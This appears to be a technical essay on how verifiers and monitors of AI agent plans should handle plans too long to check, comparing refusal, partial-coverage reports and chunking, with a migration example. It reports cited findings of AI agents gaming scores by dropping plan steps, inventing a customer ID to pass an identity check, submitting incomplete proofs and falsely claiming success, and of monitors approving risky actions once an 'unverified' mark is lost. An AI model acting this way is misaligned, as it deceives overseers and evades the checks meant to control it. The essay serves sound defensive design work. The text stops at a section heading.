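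A better reply is to concede the objection and add "steps 1 to 80 of 120" to the verdict, which takes almost no effort. Harmless plans still proceed without delay, and the caller can decide which plans deserve a closer look. Anyone who defends leaving the range out would have to show that nobody would act differently if they knew it. That may be true of Zeph's check on a finished task, since the next tasks start whatever the verifier returns.

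## The case for refusing when the plan does not fit

If the company receives a "pass" for the migration, it will run all 120 steps. The argument for refusing is that a "pass" should therefore cover all 120 steps, so a verifier that can read only 80 must not return one. It should return an explicit refusal, a statement that it cannot judge the plan, such as "180,000 tokens, limit 120,000, no verdict". Refusal here does not mean a language model declining a harmful request.

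A verifier that refuses to pass long plans can still fail them, since a violation in the first 80 steps is enough to reject the plan. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for verifying financial agents, has a gate that follows this rule. The gate accepts only when every required check passes, and it rejects when a required check proves a violation. It abstains if no check proves a violation but one of them cannot finish. It also abstains when no check applies, whereas a simple search for violations would count the plan as clean.

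The effect of a refusal depends on the system around the verifier. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several settings of a gate that checks an agent's changes to a database. In one setting, the gate records a failed check but lets the change go ahead. In another, the agent gets up to two more attempts, after which its last draft goes ahead even if it still fails. Only the strictest setting blocks the draft and ends the episode. A refusal protects the company's old database only if the system likewise blocks the plan and stops there, at least until a person has reviewed the plan or someone has split it into parts that fit.

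### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and two of them support refusal. One is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a mechanism that looks for reasons to permit access is faulty, it tends to turn away someone who should have got in, and that person complains. But a faulty mechanism that looks for reasons to exclude people tends to let the wrong person in, and nobody may notice in normal use.

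A migration verifier belongs to the second type if it searches for violations and passes the plan when it finds none. If it refused instead, someone would soon ask why the migration hadn't started.

The other principle, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. Applied to a plan, this means checking every step. But Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access at the moment it happens, so a company could also satisfy the principle with a program that checks each action just before the agent takes it. This would work well for the spending limit. To check the deletion at step 95, the program would have to keep a record from step 1 that shows whether a restore test had succeeded. Complete mediation therefore strongly supports refusing when the plan check is the only check, but supports it much less when a later check covers the same rules.

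### Verifiers that refuse by design

The Linux kernel applies a fail-safe default to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty one could crash the machine, so a verifier in the kernel first simulates the paths the program could take. Since Linux 5.2 (2019), the verifier has had a limit of one million processed instructions, counted across all paths. If it reaches that limit, the kernel refuses to load the program, even if the program is harmless. Developers of large eBPF programs therefore have to simplify or split their code until the verifier can finish.

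SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, similarly penalizes wrong answers but not "unknown" ones. Under its 2024 rules, a tool earns 2 points for correctly answering that a program satisfies a property, 1 point for correctly reporting a violation, and 0 for answering "unknown". It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for wrongly declaring a program correct.

Suppose a tool is about to answer "correct" and has probability q of being right. Its expected score is 2q − 32(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds 32/34, or about 94%. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer. In the earlier invented example, a plan that passed the partial check had a 99.7% chance of being sound, so a tool would score higher on average by guessing "correct" than by answering "unknown". (SV-COMP also asks for a witness, evidence that other programs can check, which makes guessing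 harder.) How certain a tool should be before it answers "correct" depends on how much harm a wrong "pass" would do.

Proof checkers are stricter, and a proof with a missing step is similar to a plan whose end the verifier has not read. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, an author can write "sorry" wherever a proof is missing. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a gate that refuses any file that still contains one. To test it, the researchers altered mathematical statements, for instance by dropping an assumption, then locked them and asked a language model for proofs. In 100 runs, the model returned the file unchanged 78 times and proved a statement that was still true 11 times. Six of the other files did not compile. The remaining five either left a "sorry" in place or restored the missing assumption, and the gate refused all five. When a prompt forbade the model to give up, the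 number of such files rose to eight, and the gate refused those too. Pressure to finish therefore made the model somewhat more likely to submit incomplete work, and an automatic "pass" would do the most damage under that pressure.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents in a loop, recommends refusal as the default for anything a gate cannot check. It also documents gates refusing when they should not have. In 84 of 233 deliberately altered cases, a gate found the problem but reported that it could not reach a diagnosis, so the loop stopped when it should have tried again. A migration verifier would make the same mistake if it found a violation at step 30 but reported only that the plan was too long.

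### Claude Code and conversations that are too long to check

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, faces this problem in everyday use. In its auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. The remaining text is shorter but still grows as the session continues.

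According to Anthropic's *Error reference* in May 2026, when a conversation outgrew the classifier's context window, Claude Code displayed a message saying so and stating that it was "falling back to manual approval". The user could then approve or deny the action. In non-interactive mode, where a script starts the agent and nobody is there to answer, the run aborted. The stated reason was that a transcript only grows, so retrying could not succeed.

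Anthropic has since made the non-interactive case less drastic. According to the current documentation, Claude Code can first shorten the conversation by compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. If it cannot do this on its own, it still asks the user in an interactive session. In a non-interactive run with no separate tool for answering permission requests, the action does not run, but the agent can continue with work that doesn't need the classifier. Claude Code tells the agent, in one of its denial messages, that the action "was not reviewed and did not run".

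This is still a refusal, because no unreviewed action goes ahead without a person's approval, but it is less disruptive than aborting the run. However, an unattended agent may skip the step it could not take and keep working for some time. In the company's migration, that could mean copying more tables into a half-finished database.

Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's servers review it and return no verdict, and it stops the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. Earlier versions kept denying actions without stopping the turn. If a user's own script changes a command after the review, Claude Code denies that command too, since the review no longer covers what would run. According to the documentation, this denial is not a judgement that the action is unsafe. The distinction is useful to an agent because it needs a different plan if an action is unsafe, but may only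 need a shorter conversation if the action was not checked.

After compaction, a later review may depend on a summary of the early steps. If the summary doesn't mention that the agent never ran a restore test, a deletion may look routine. The compacted text fits the window, so there is no length error to warn anyone.

Developers who build their own verifier on Anthropic's models get a basic refusal by default, because the API rejects a request if the input and the space reserved for the answer together exceed the context limit. The documentation lists "Prompt is too long" among the possible errors. The error does not help if the developer's code cuts the text before sending it or, as Zeph does, treats a failed call as a "pass".

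### How agents respond to a refusal

Refusing plans because of their length also gives agents a reason to shorten them, and the easiest way to do that is to leave steps out. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, studied a similar incentive in plans for new business ventures, though there the reward for leaving things out was a higher score.

The plans, which he calls routes, are chains of steps written by a language model. They lead from a company's present position to a final goal worth V. Step i has a cost cᵢ and a probability of success pᵢ. A program scores the route by working backwards from Rₙ = V with the formula

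Rᵢ = −cᵢ + pᵢ · Rᵢ₊₁

where Rᵢ is the value of the plan from step i onwards. Suppose one step costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of success, and everything after it is worth $10 million. The plan from that step on is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10, or $4 million. If the author deletes the step and connects its neighbours, the value at that point rises to $10 million, although the work still has to be done. In general, deleting step k changes the score of the whole route by

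Δₖ = (p₀ · p₁ · … · pₖ₋₁) · [cₖ + (1 − pₖ) · Rₖ₊₁]

The first factor is the probability of reaching step k. The bracket contains the cost that the author no longer has to count and the value previously lost to the risk of failure.

All 26 routes in the experiment contained at least one step whose deletion raised the score. A language model told to improve the score, but not told about this loophole, exploited it in 21 of them. A judge that could read everything compared each original with a version missing one step. In all 26 pairs, it recognised the original as more complete but still preferred the shortened plan.

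Manchuliantsau's remedy is GATE, a program that withholds the score when a plan claims a change that none of its steps accounts for, and returns a list of what is missing. GATE refused all 26 routes from which he had removed a step and none of the 26 originals. When the model trying to improve the score received these refusals, its next revision repaired the gap in 47 of 54 cases. The number of routes it improved without leaving such a gap rose from 1 to 13. But in 17 of the 26, the model still produced at least one version that had a gap and scored higher than the original.

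The repairs are the most relevant result for plan verifiers, because they suggest that an agent can act on a refusal when it is told what the problem is. The perfect result on the original plans is weaker evidence, because GATE compares each route with records derived from the original plan, so an unaltered plan partly matches itself by construction. An adversarial model that knew how the checker worked and could write those records evaded the missing-step check in all six test cases. The sample is also small, and Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial version of GATE.

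GATE refuses plans because steps are missing, whereas the migration verifier would refuse them because they have too many steps. If the agent is told only that its plan is too long, it may shorten the plan by merging the deletion into a vague step called "finalise migration". If the company refuses plans for length, it also needs a way to confirm that the resubmitted plan still describes the same work.

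### What a strict rule can guarantee

A system can also refuse to accept an agent's claim that it has finished. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that turns a goal into a series of states, each with a test that a program can run. The agent can reach the final state, "done", only if every test on the way has run and passed. Otherwise it stalls and records why.

Deng proves that such an agent never reports success falsely, given three assumptions. First, a test passes only when the condition it tests for is true. Second, the software does not let the agent skip a test on the way to "done". Third, the conditions together imply the goal, written (g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ G. If the agent has reached "done", every test ran and passed, so every condition is true and the goal is met. A test that fails by mistake can only stall the agent.

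The third assumption is the difficult one, because a language model writes the tests. In an early trial, a weak model turned a request for a file called "hello.py" into tests for "hellopy.py", and the agent passed them. Deng therefore added an audit that compares the tests with the wording of the goal before the agent starts. The audit can catch a missing filename or requirement, but Deng does not claim that it catches every difference in meaning.

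The main experiment ran three systems on the same 70 programming tasks with three language models, for a total of 1,050 runs per system. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of its runs. Reflexion, which has an agent reflect on its mistakes and try again, did so in 8.10%. StateFlow, which also organises work into states but doesn't require a passed test before "done", did so in 25.05%.

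Goal-Autopilot stalled in 928 of its 1,050 runs, and in 866 of those the audit stopped it before the agent took any action. It solved none of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. It also showed no clear benefit on the 20 smaller "trap" tasks, where all three systems rarely made false claims. In a separate trial of 35 runs, the audit blocked seven that would have produced working code.

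A system can also reach a low rate of false success per run by attempting very little. Someone who receives the message "done" needs to know how often it is wrong. Deng's success rates imply that Goal-Autopilot made 80 true claims of success and 10 false ones, so about one claim in nine was false. (One results table gives 85 true successes, but its outcomes then add up to 1,055 runs.) For both Reflexion and StateFlow, nearly half the claims were false, so the strict rule did make "done" more trustworthy overall. On SWE-bench Lite, though, all five of Goal-Autopilot's claims of success were false. A rule that every check must pass is only as reliable as the checks, and a plan verifier with a badly written rule about restore tests would have the same problem even if it read all 120 steps.

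### The verifier tax

An agent whose unsafe action is blocked may not find a safe one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings and retail orders under written policies. They ran 2,970 episodes with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest design, the same model planned, chose each action and checked it against the policy before it ran.

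The checks blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended successfully and without a violation. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered and completed the task at most 21% of the time, and it almost never recovered in the complex retail tasks. The extra checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. In a common failure, the model invented a customer ID to get past the identity check.

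These results are a serious objection to any system that assumes a refused agent will recover by itself, but they are weaker evidence against refusal. After three rejections in a turn, the system accepted the agent's last proposal by default so that the episode could continue. Sah and colleagues reasonably count any resulting violation as unsafe, but the gate they tested eventually let rejected proposals through. A gate that never did so would have prevented some of the unsafe successes, though it would probably have left more tasks unfinished.

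The headline figure of 94% also needs care, because it refers to non-compliant actions in the abstract but to episodes in the introduction. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade for certainty, "Very Low", because it comes from a single study of one kind of task with no confidence interval. They mention two other benchmarks with a similar gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks, but neither reproduces the figures. On one of them, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

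Other gates have had better results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested gates written in ordinary code that look up facts in a database. In one task, a user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without the gate did so in at most 1 of 16. In another task, the gate kept blocking a forbidden action and the agent kept proposing it, so the agent failed all five runs. According to Dantas and colleagues, a system called Agent-C avoids such loops by generating a permitted action instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the measure of useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

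All of these gates rejected a particular action as wrong. A verifier that refuses a plan for its length rejects no particular action, so the agent has none to replace or disguise. The agent can ask a person to read the rest, or submit the plan in smaller parts. The verifier tax is therefore a warning about what agents do when they don't know how to meet a requirement, and a length limit with clear instructions is easier to meet than most.

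### Handing the decision to a person

A refusal often ends with a request for human approval, which is only useful if the human pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. The company commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

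The testers also became less careful. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they answered 50 or more requests.

This is a company's evidence for a change to its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers may take more care with a database they are responsible for. The classifier's 89% also applies only to the commands in this experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and it is evidence against a system that constantly sends people refusals.

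Refusing a whole plan may work better than asking about one command at a time. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read plans before answering, though it doesn't show that they find the dangerous steps, since they also reject plans when they want something different. If auto mode has handled approvals all afternoon and the user then gets one question because the conversation has grown too long, they haven't been worn down by 50 earlier ones. But they may know less about what the agent has been doing, and would need a good account of it to answer well.

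Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The migration is one of these changes because it would delete a company's only other copy of its records.

### When refusing is worth the cost

Let p be the probability of a serious fault in the unverified tail, L the loss if that fault goes through, and c the cost of refusing, including any review and delay. If the review would catch every fault, refusing is worthwhile when

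p · L > c

Suppose the tail of a plan has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a fault would cost the company $50,000. The expected loss from proceeding is then $1,000, so a $60 review is worth it. If a fault would cost only $100, the expected loss is $2 and the same review would waste money.

With a loss of $50,000, refusing is the better choice as long as p is above 60/50,000, or 0.12%. In the earlier invented example, about 0.3% of the plans that passed a partial check were faulty. At that rate, the expected loss would be about $150, so the company should refuse even if the check finds no faults in the first 80 steps.

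Refusal is less valuable when the reviewer misses faults. If the reviewer catches a fraction r of them, refusal is worthwhile only when r · p · L > c. In the $1,000 case, the reviewer has to catch more than 6% of faults to justify the $60. At the testers' average of 13.6%, the review saves $136 on average. At the 5% they managed after 50 requests, it saves only $50, so a review that careless is not worth doing. Someone who spends $60 worth of time reading 40 steps would presumably do much better than someone clicking through prompts.

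Delay can also change the answer. If the migration has to happen during this weekend's maintenance window and missing it would cost $2,000, then refusing costs more than the $1,000 it could save, unless the review can finish in time.

The loss L is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on steps the verifier has not read. A company can work out an upper limit from the agent's permissions. An agent that can only write to a test folder cannot cause a $50,000 loss in its last 40 steps, whatever they contain. The migration agent has admin access from step 60 onwards, so the company has to assume a loss of $50,000 rather than $100, even if the first 80 steps are harmless.

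## The case for reporting what was checked and what was not

A verifier that stops at step 80 of the migration still has useful findings. The first 80 steps spend $360, run no restore test and leave admin access open. The verifier can return these findings along with "steps 1 to 80 checked, 81 to 120 not checked". The verdict is still inconclusive, but the caller can see where the check ended. An ordinary "pass" would hide the 40 unchecked steps, and a refusal with no details would omit the findings.

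Reporting what was checked helps most when the caller treats different plans differently. In the earlier invented example, 993 long plans passed a partial check and about 0.3% of them were faulty. Suppose a fault would cost $50,000 in 100 of those plans and $100 in the other 893, and a $60 review catches every fault. Running all the plans without review has an expected loss of about $15,300, and reviewing all of them costs about $59,600. A caller who knows that the checks were partial can review only the 100 high-stakes plans, for an expected total of about $6,300. But a caller who ignores the report does no better than with a partial check that isn't reported, and a caller who blocks every partially checked plan does no better than with a verifier that refuses such plans.

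### Conditional model checking

Software model checkers often run out of time or memory, and a conventional one then reports only that it failed, even if it had already covered most of the program. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Conditional Model Checking* that the tool should always return a condition Ψ. The program obeys its specification as long as it stays within the states where Ψ holds.

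- If the tool verifies the whole program, Ψ is simply "true".
- If it finds a bug, it reports the bug, and Ψ can still cover the parts that are free of errors.
- If it runs out of resources, Ψ covers whatever it had verified by then.

In their format, Ψ is an automaton, a diagram of the program's paths in which each transition carries an assumption. The assumption is "false" where a path leads to a state the tool had not explored when it ran out of resources. A second tool follows the diagram as it explores the program, and abandons a path once the diagram marks everything ahead as verified. The migration plan has only one path, so the transition from step 80 to step 81 would carry the assumption "false".

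Their example is a program with two branches. One branch counts up to a million in a loop, and the other multiplies 5 by 6 and asserts that the result is at least 5. An analysis that tracks logical relations between variables can verify the loop but cannot handle the multiplication. An analysis that tracks exact values can do the multiplication, but would have to work through the loop one number at a time. Neither can verify the program alone. If the first passes its condition to the second, the second skips the loop and verifies the remaining branch. In the technical report that preceded the paper, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) write the condition for a similar program as (pc = 13) ⇒ (r ≥ x), which means "assuming that r is at least x at line 13".

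They tested this on hard problems from a software verification competition, with a limit of 15 minutes for each. The exact-value analysis ran for up to 100 seconds before the other took over. This combination solved 67 problems when the second analysis started from scratch. When the second analysis received the condition, the combination solved 75 and took 56% of the time. It found the bug in one program in 21 seconds, while no other configuration could solve that program. However, with a condition, the combination failed on seven problems it had solved without one, because the automaton was so detailed that the second analysis could no longer merge similar states and had more work to do.

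Passing on a condition also requires a tool that can read it. *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*, by Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues, notes that most verifiers cannot do this. SoSy-Lab's *Combining Verifiers* names two verifiers that support a common format, CPAchecker and Ultimate.

Beyer and colleagues also count bounded model checking as a sound form of conditional model checking if the tool states its bound as a condition.

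### Making assumptions explicit

A checker can also leave gaps after going through an entire program, because it takes shortcuts. In *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012) have each checker write down its shortcuts as named assumptions. Every claim about the program is then fully verified, partially verified under the listed assumptions, or not verified.

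They illustrate this with a short method that receives two objects, each holding a nonzero number. If the numbers have the same sign, the method flips the sign of the first. It then returns their product, which should always be negative. This fails if the product is too large to store correctly, or if both arguments refer to the same object, since flipping one number then flips the other. Clousot, a tool that examines code without running it, reports no problem because it assumes that neither case occurs. Pex, a tool that generates tests, finds the shared-object error but misses the error caused by large products.

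Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the assumptions that Clousot relied on, and P the claim that the result is negative. Christakis and colleagues then have Pex test

(a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃) ∨ P

Clousot's proof already covers the case where all three assumptions hold. If any of them fails, P has to hold without the proof. Pex now looks for inputs that make the whole formula false, and it finds both errors. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, a follow-up by Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, uses test generation to complement such partial results.

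The migration verifier could report that the plan satisfies the spending rule if steps 81 to 120 spend no more than $140. A second check would then only have to test that assumption.

This method records only the shortcuts that a checker takes deliberately. Christakis and colleagues state that the method does not handle or prevent mistakes caused by bugs in the checker. Similarly, a migration verifier that overlooks the admin access granted in step 60 can report that it received the step, but not that it missed the access.

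### A verdict record for the migration

For the migration, a record with the coverage, the findings and the assumptions could look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Plan fingerprint | Hash of the full text of all 120 steps |
| Total steps | 120 |
| Steps read | 1 to 80 |
| Restore test before deletion | Inconclusive. No test and no deletion so far. Holds if any later deletion comes after a successful test. |
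| Spending within $500 | Inconclusive. $360 spent so far. Holds if steps 81 to 120 spend at most $140. |
| Admin access revoked by the end | Inconclusive. Access from step 60 is still open. Holds if a later step revokes it and no access is open at the end. |
| Reason for stopping | Input limit reached after 120,000 of 180,000 tokens |
| Permitted next | Run nothing beyond step 80. Send steps 81 to 120 to a second check or to a person. |

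A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the hash. If the agent rewrites step 95 after the check, the hash no longer matches the one in the record, so the record no longer applies.

Ordinary code has to fill in the fingerprint and the step counts, because a judge that receives only 80 steps cannot count the others. The code has to compute the fingerprint and the total before it shortens the text, or the record will describe an 80-step plan that the verifier read in full.

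The caller could run steps 1 to 80 and then pause. The old database would still exist, and spending would be within the limit. But stopping midway would leave the company with open admin access and a half-finished move.

If the migration hasn't started, it is usually better to hold the whole plan and send the last 40 steps to a second verifier. They contain 60,000 tokens, half of what the verifier can read, and would cost $0.60 at OpenAI's ordinary rate for GPT-6 Astra. The second verifier also needs the findings from the record, including the $360 already spent.

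### Agents and tools that report an unknown result

A verifier also needs a status for checks that produce no answer. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, built one into an agent that handles requests by calling tools. Suppose a user asks for weather forecasts for Paris and Nice. A planning program chooses which tools to call. After each call that should deliver a forecast, a language model compares the result with the request and answers SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or UNKNOWN. The software marks the request as complete only if the answer is SUPPORTED and a set of coded checks passes. It treats an invalid answer as UNKNOWN, which leaves the request incomplete. Zeph's verifier, by contrast, returns "complete" when its model call fails.

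The planning program makes a similar distinction. It returns NOPLAN if it has searched every reachable state without finding a plan, and LIMIT if it reaches its limit of 2,048 states first. NOPLAN proves that no sequence of calls can meet the request, at least within the system's model of its tools, while LIMIT leaves open whether a plan exists.

The experiments don't show how much the UNKNOWN status helps. When Shrestha and colleagues removed the entire language-model verifier, scores on four benchmarks fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and on three of them the drop could have been due to chance. The verifier also runs after the call, so it can withhold the completion mark but cannot undo a payment.

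An "unknown" status also doesn't help when a check finishes but misses the fault. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve command-line tasks and check their own solutions. They recorded each check as "error", "no-error" or "unresolved", where "unresolved" includes checks that failed or timed out. More than 99% of the checks gave a usable result, but when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. An independent verifier may do better than an agent checking its own work, but a complete coverage report doesn't show that it did.

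CLI Agent Spec's *Silent Data Truncation*, from a set of design guidelines for command-line tools, covers tools that shorten the data an agent sends. In one example, an agent attaches 11 tags to an item that allows 10, and the tool drops the last tag and reports success. The guidelines require a warning with the code FIELD_TRUNCATED, the field's name, and its original and new lengths. The preferred approach is for the tool to declare its limits and reject oversized input before it does anything. If a remote service shortens the data anyway, the software should compare what it sent with what came back and add the warning itself.

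The guidelines score tools from 0 to 3. A tool that truncates silently gets 0, one that warns only in prose gets 1, one that gives the structured warning gets 2, and one that rejects the input gets 3. The guidelines include no data on whether agents act on the warnings, but experimental evidence indicates that notes in prose are unreliable.

### When the "unverified" note disappears

In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), Hu tested language models that act as monitors, approving or refusing an agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, that would be legitimate only with verified authorisation. Each monitor saw four versions of every action. One version made no claim about authorisation. In another, a planning agent asserted that the action was authorised, and this claim was marked "(UNVERIFIED)". The other two stated that the action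 was authorised, one with no mark and one marked "VERIFIED". A careful monitor should approve only the version marked "VERIFIED".

The table gives the average approval of the risky actions in percent.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
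| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4 | 64.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 88.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0 | 83.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When Hu removed the mark, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Without the mark, most monitors treated the claim almost as if someone had verified it. Removing the mark also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planning agent, so these figures measure the effect of losing both.

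Six of the eleven monitors approved most of the risky actions even when a claim was marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% with no claim and 99% with a claim marked as unverified. The mark also made some monitors more cautious overall, cutting Llama-3.1-8B's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

Hu then tested whether the mark disappears in ordinary use, when nobody has tampered with the messages. Language models that summarised a message for the next agent dropped the unverified status in 10 to 13% of cases. Models that compressed messages for storage in an agent's memory dropped it in 36 to 90%, depending on the model. When a message passed through both a summariser and a memory compressor, three monitors approved 57 to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when they saw the original mark.

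None of the remedies that Hu tested worked reliably across models.

- Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect on two models but increased it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B became much less willing to approve harmless requests with verified authorisation.
- Adding the mark back at the end of messages that had lost it lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but it remained between 41% and 69%.
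- With a better summariser, the wording survived in 98% of messages, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summary often stated the authorisation first and moved the caveat to the end.
- Putting the status in a structured field inside the message helped with one summariser and hurt with another. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in more than 80% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 10%.

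Replacing the mark with a stronger warning did reduce approval of the risky actions to zero on the three monitors Hu tried it on, but in those tests the warning reached the monitor intact.

Most of these monitors are small models, and none is a current flagship, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The experiment also tested claims of authorisation, not reports of partial checks. But a summariser could just as easily shorten "steps 1 to 80 checked, 81 to 120 not checked" to "plan checked", which would again hide that the migration plan was only partly checked.

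### Enforcing the status in code

Hu recommends that systems carry the status as structured data attached to the claim, separately from the text, but did not build such a system. For a fixed plan, the code is simple. The executor, the program that runs the steps, allows step i only if

- the plan's fingerprint matches the one in the record;
- no rule has the result "fail"; and
- i is no higher than the last step in an unbroken run of checked steps from step 1.

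The whole plan counts as passed only if the verifier has read every step and every rule has the result "pass". If the record is missing or malformed, the executor runs nothing.

The executor has to be the only route to the database, since an agent with its own login could run the deletion directly. The agent must also be unable to edit the record. People and other agents can still receive a prose summary. Even if they shorten it to "migration plan checked", the executor stops before step 81, because it compares step numbers and doesn't use the summary.

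## The case for splitting the plan and checking every part

In chunking, code splits a plan or trace into parts that each fit the verifier, and the verifier checks every part. Sending the last 40 steps of the migration to a second check is a simple example. Chunking leaves no steps unchecked at the end and doesn't need a larger context window. But a rule about the whole plan may be impossible to check in any single part, so every part can pass even though the plan breaks the rule.

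### Where to cut

The simplest method splits the plan into segments of a fixed length. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends scanning the segments of a long prompt in parallel. Parallel scanning is fast, and it suits a search for planted instructions because one segment usually contains the whole instruction. But when the verifier checks one segment, it cannot use anything it found in another.

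Cutting a plan at fixed points can also separate steps that belong together. Overlapping windows make this less likely. Suppose each window holds 40 steps and shares 10 with the next. The windows then cover steps 1 to 40, 31 to 70, 61 to 100 and 91 to 120, and any 11 consecutive steps appear together in at least one window. The verifier reads 150 steps instead of 120. Overlap doesn't help with the restore rule, since the test that justifies the deletion at step 95 could be as far back as step 12. It can also introduce errors in totals, because a purchase at step 35 appears in two windows and may be counted twice.

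A third method cuts the plan where a sub-task ends, for example after the agent has copied one table. Steps that depend on each other mostly stay together, so the next check needs fewer facts from earlier parts. But sub-tasks vary in length, and code still has to split any that exceed the verifier's window.

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing agents' traces, combines two of these methods. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built it with Meridian Labs. It is mainly for research after the fact. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents traces as a way to learn why an agent failed as well as how often. Meridian Labs (2026) added automatic splitting in version 0.4.20, in March.

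A session with a modern coding agent can involve several sub-agents and tens of millions of tokens, according to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*. When a developer turns on "timeline" mode, Scout first separates the main agent's conversation from those of the sub-agents. If a conversation is too long for the scanning model, Scout splits it into segments that fit within 80% of the model's context window. With a window of 120,000 tokens, a segment could hold 96,000 tokens, or 64 steps of the migration.

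Scout leaves some text out by default, including system messages and the conversations of small helper agents, such as one that checks shell commands. A developer can also set it to scan only what came after the last compaction, which leaves the beginning unread instead of the end. So a coverage record is still useful even when a tool splits the text automatically.

### Three chunks that each pass

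Two chunks would be enough for the migration, but three chunks of 40 steps leave half of the verifier's limit free for rules and notes. The ten purchases total $180 in the first chunk, $180 in the second and $240 in the third. Each total is below $500, so each chunk passes the spending rule even though the whole plan costs $600.

A verifier that reads only one chunk cannot reliably check the other two rules. The third chunk contains the deletion at step 95 but no restore test, and the verifier cannot tell whether an earlier chunk contains the test. If it passes the chunk, it misses the violation. If it fails every chunk that has a deletion without a test, it rejects sound plans that ran the test at step 70. The admin access rule has the same problem with later chunks, because the second chunk contains the grant at step 60 and a revocation could still follow in the third.

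How the verdicts are combined also matters. Scout asks the model the same question about each segment and then merges the answers. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes the available merging rules, and the default depends on the type of answer. The defaults would apply to the three chunks as follows.

| Question about each chunk | Default rule for merging | Result for the migration |
|---|---|---|
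| Does this part break a rule? (yes or no) | "Yes" if any answer is "yes" | "No", if each chunk looks compliant by itself |
| How much does this part spend? (a number) | Mean | $200 |
| Is this part compliant or a violation? (one label) | Most common label | "Compliant", even if one chunk of the three is labelled a violation |
| What does this part do? (free text) | A language model writes a synthesis | Depends on whether the model adds up the three amounts |

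The first rule is right for a question such as "Did the agent do anything harmful?", since one harmful segment is enough. It would be wrong for "Did the agent finish the task?", because an agent may announce success in one segment and discover in the next that the work failed. None of the built-in rules adds numbers, but developers can write their own rule, and one that sums the three answers would return $600. Scout does not merge results across agents, so if three sub-agents each spent $200, the developer would have to add the amounts separately.

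### Carrying facts forward

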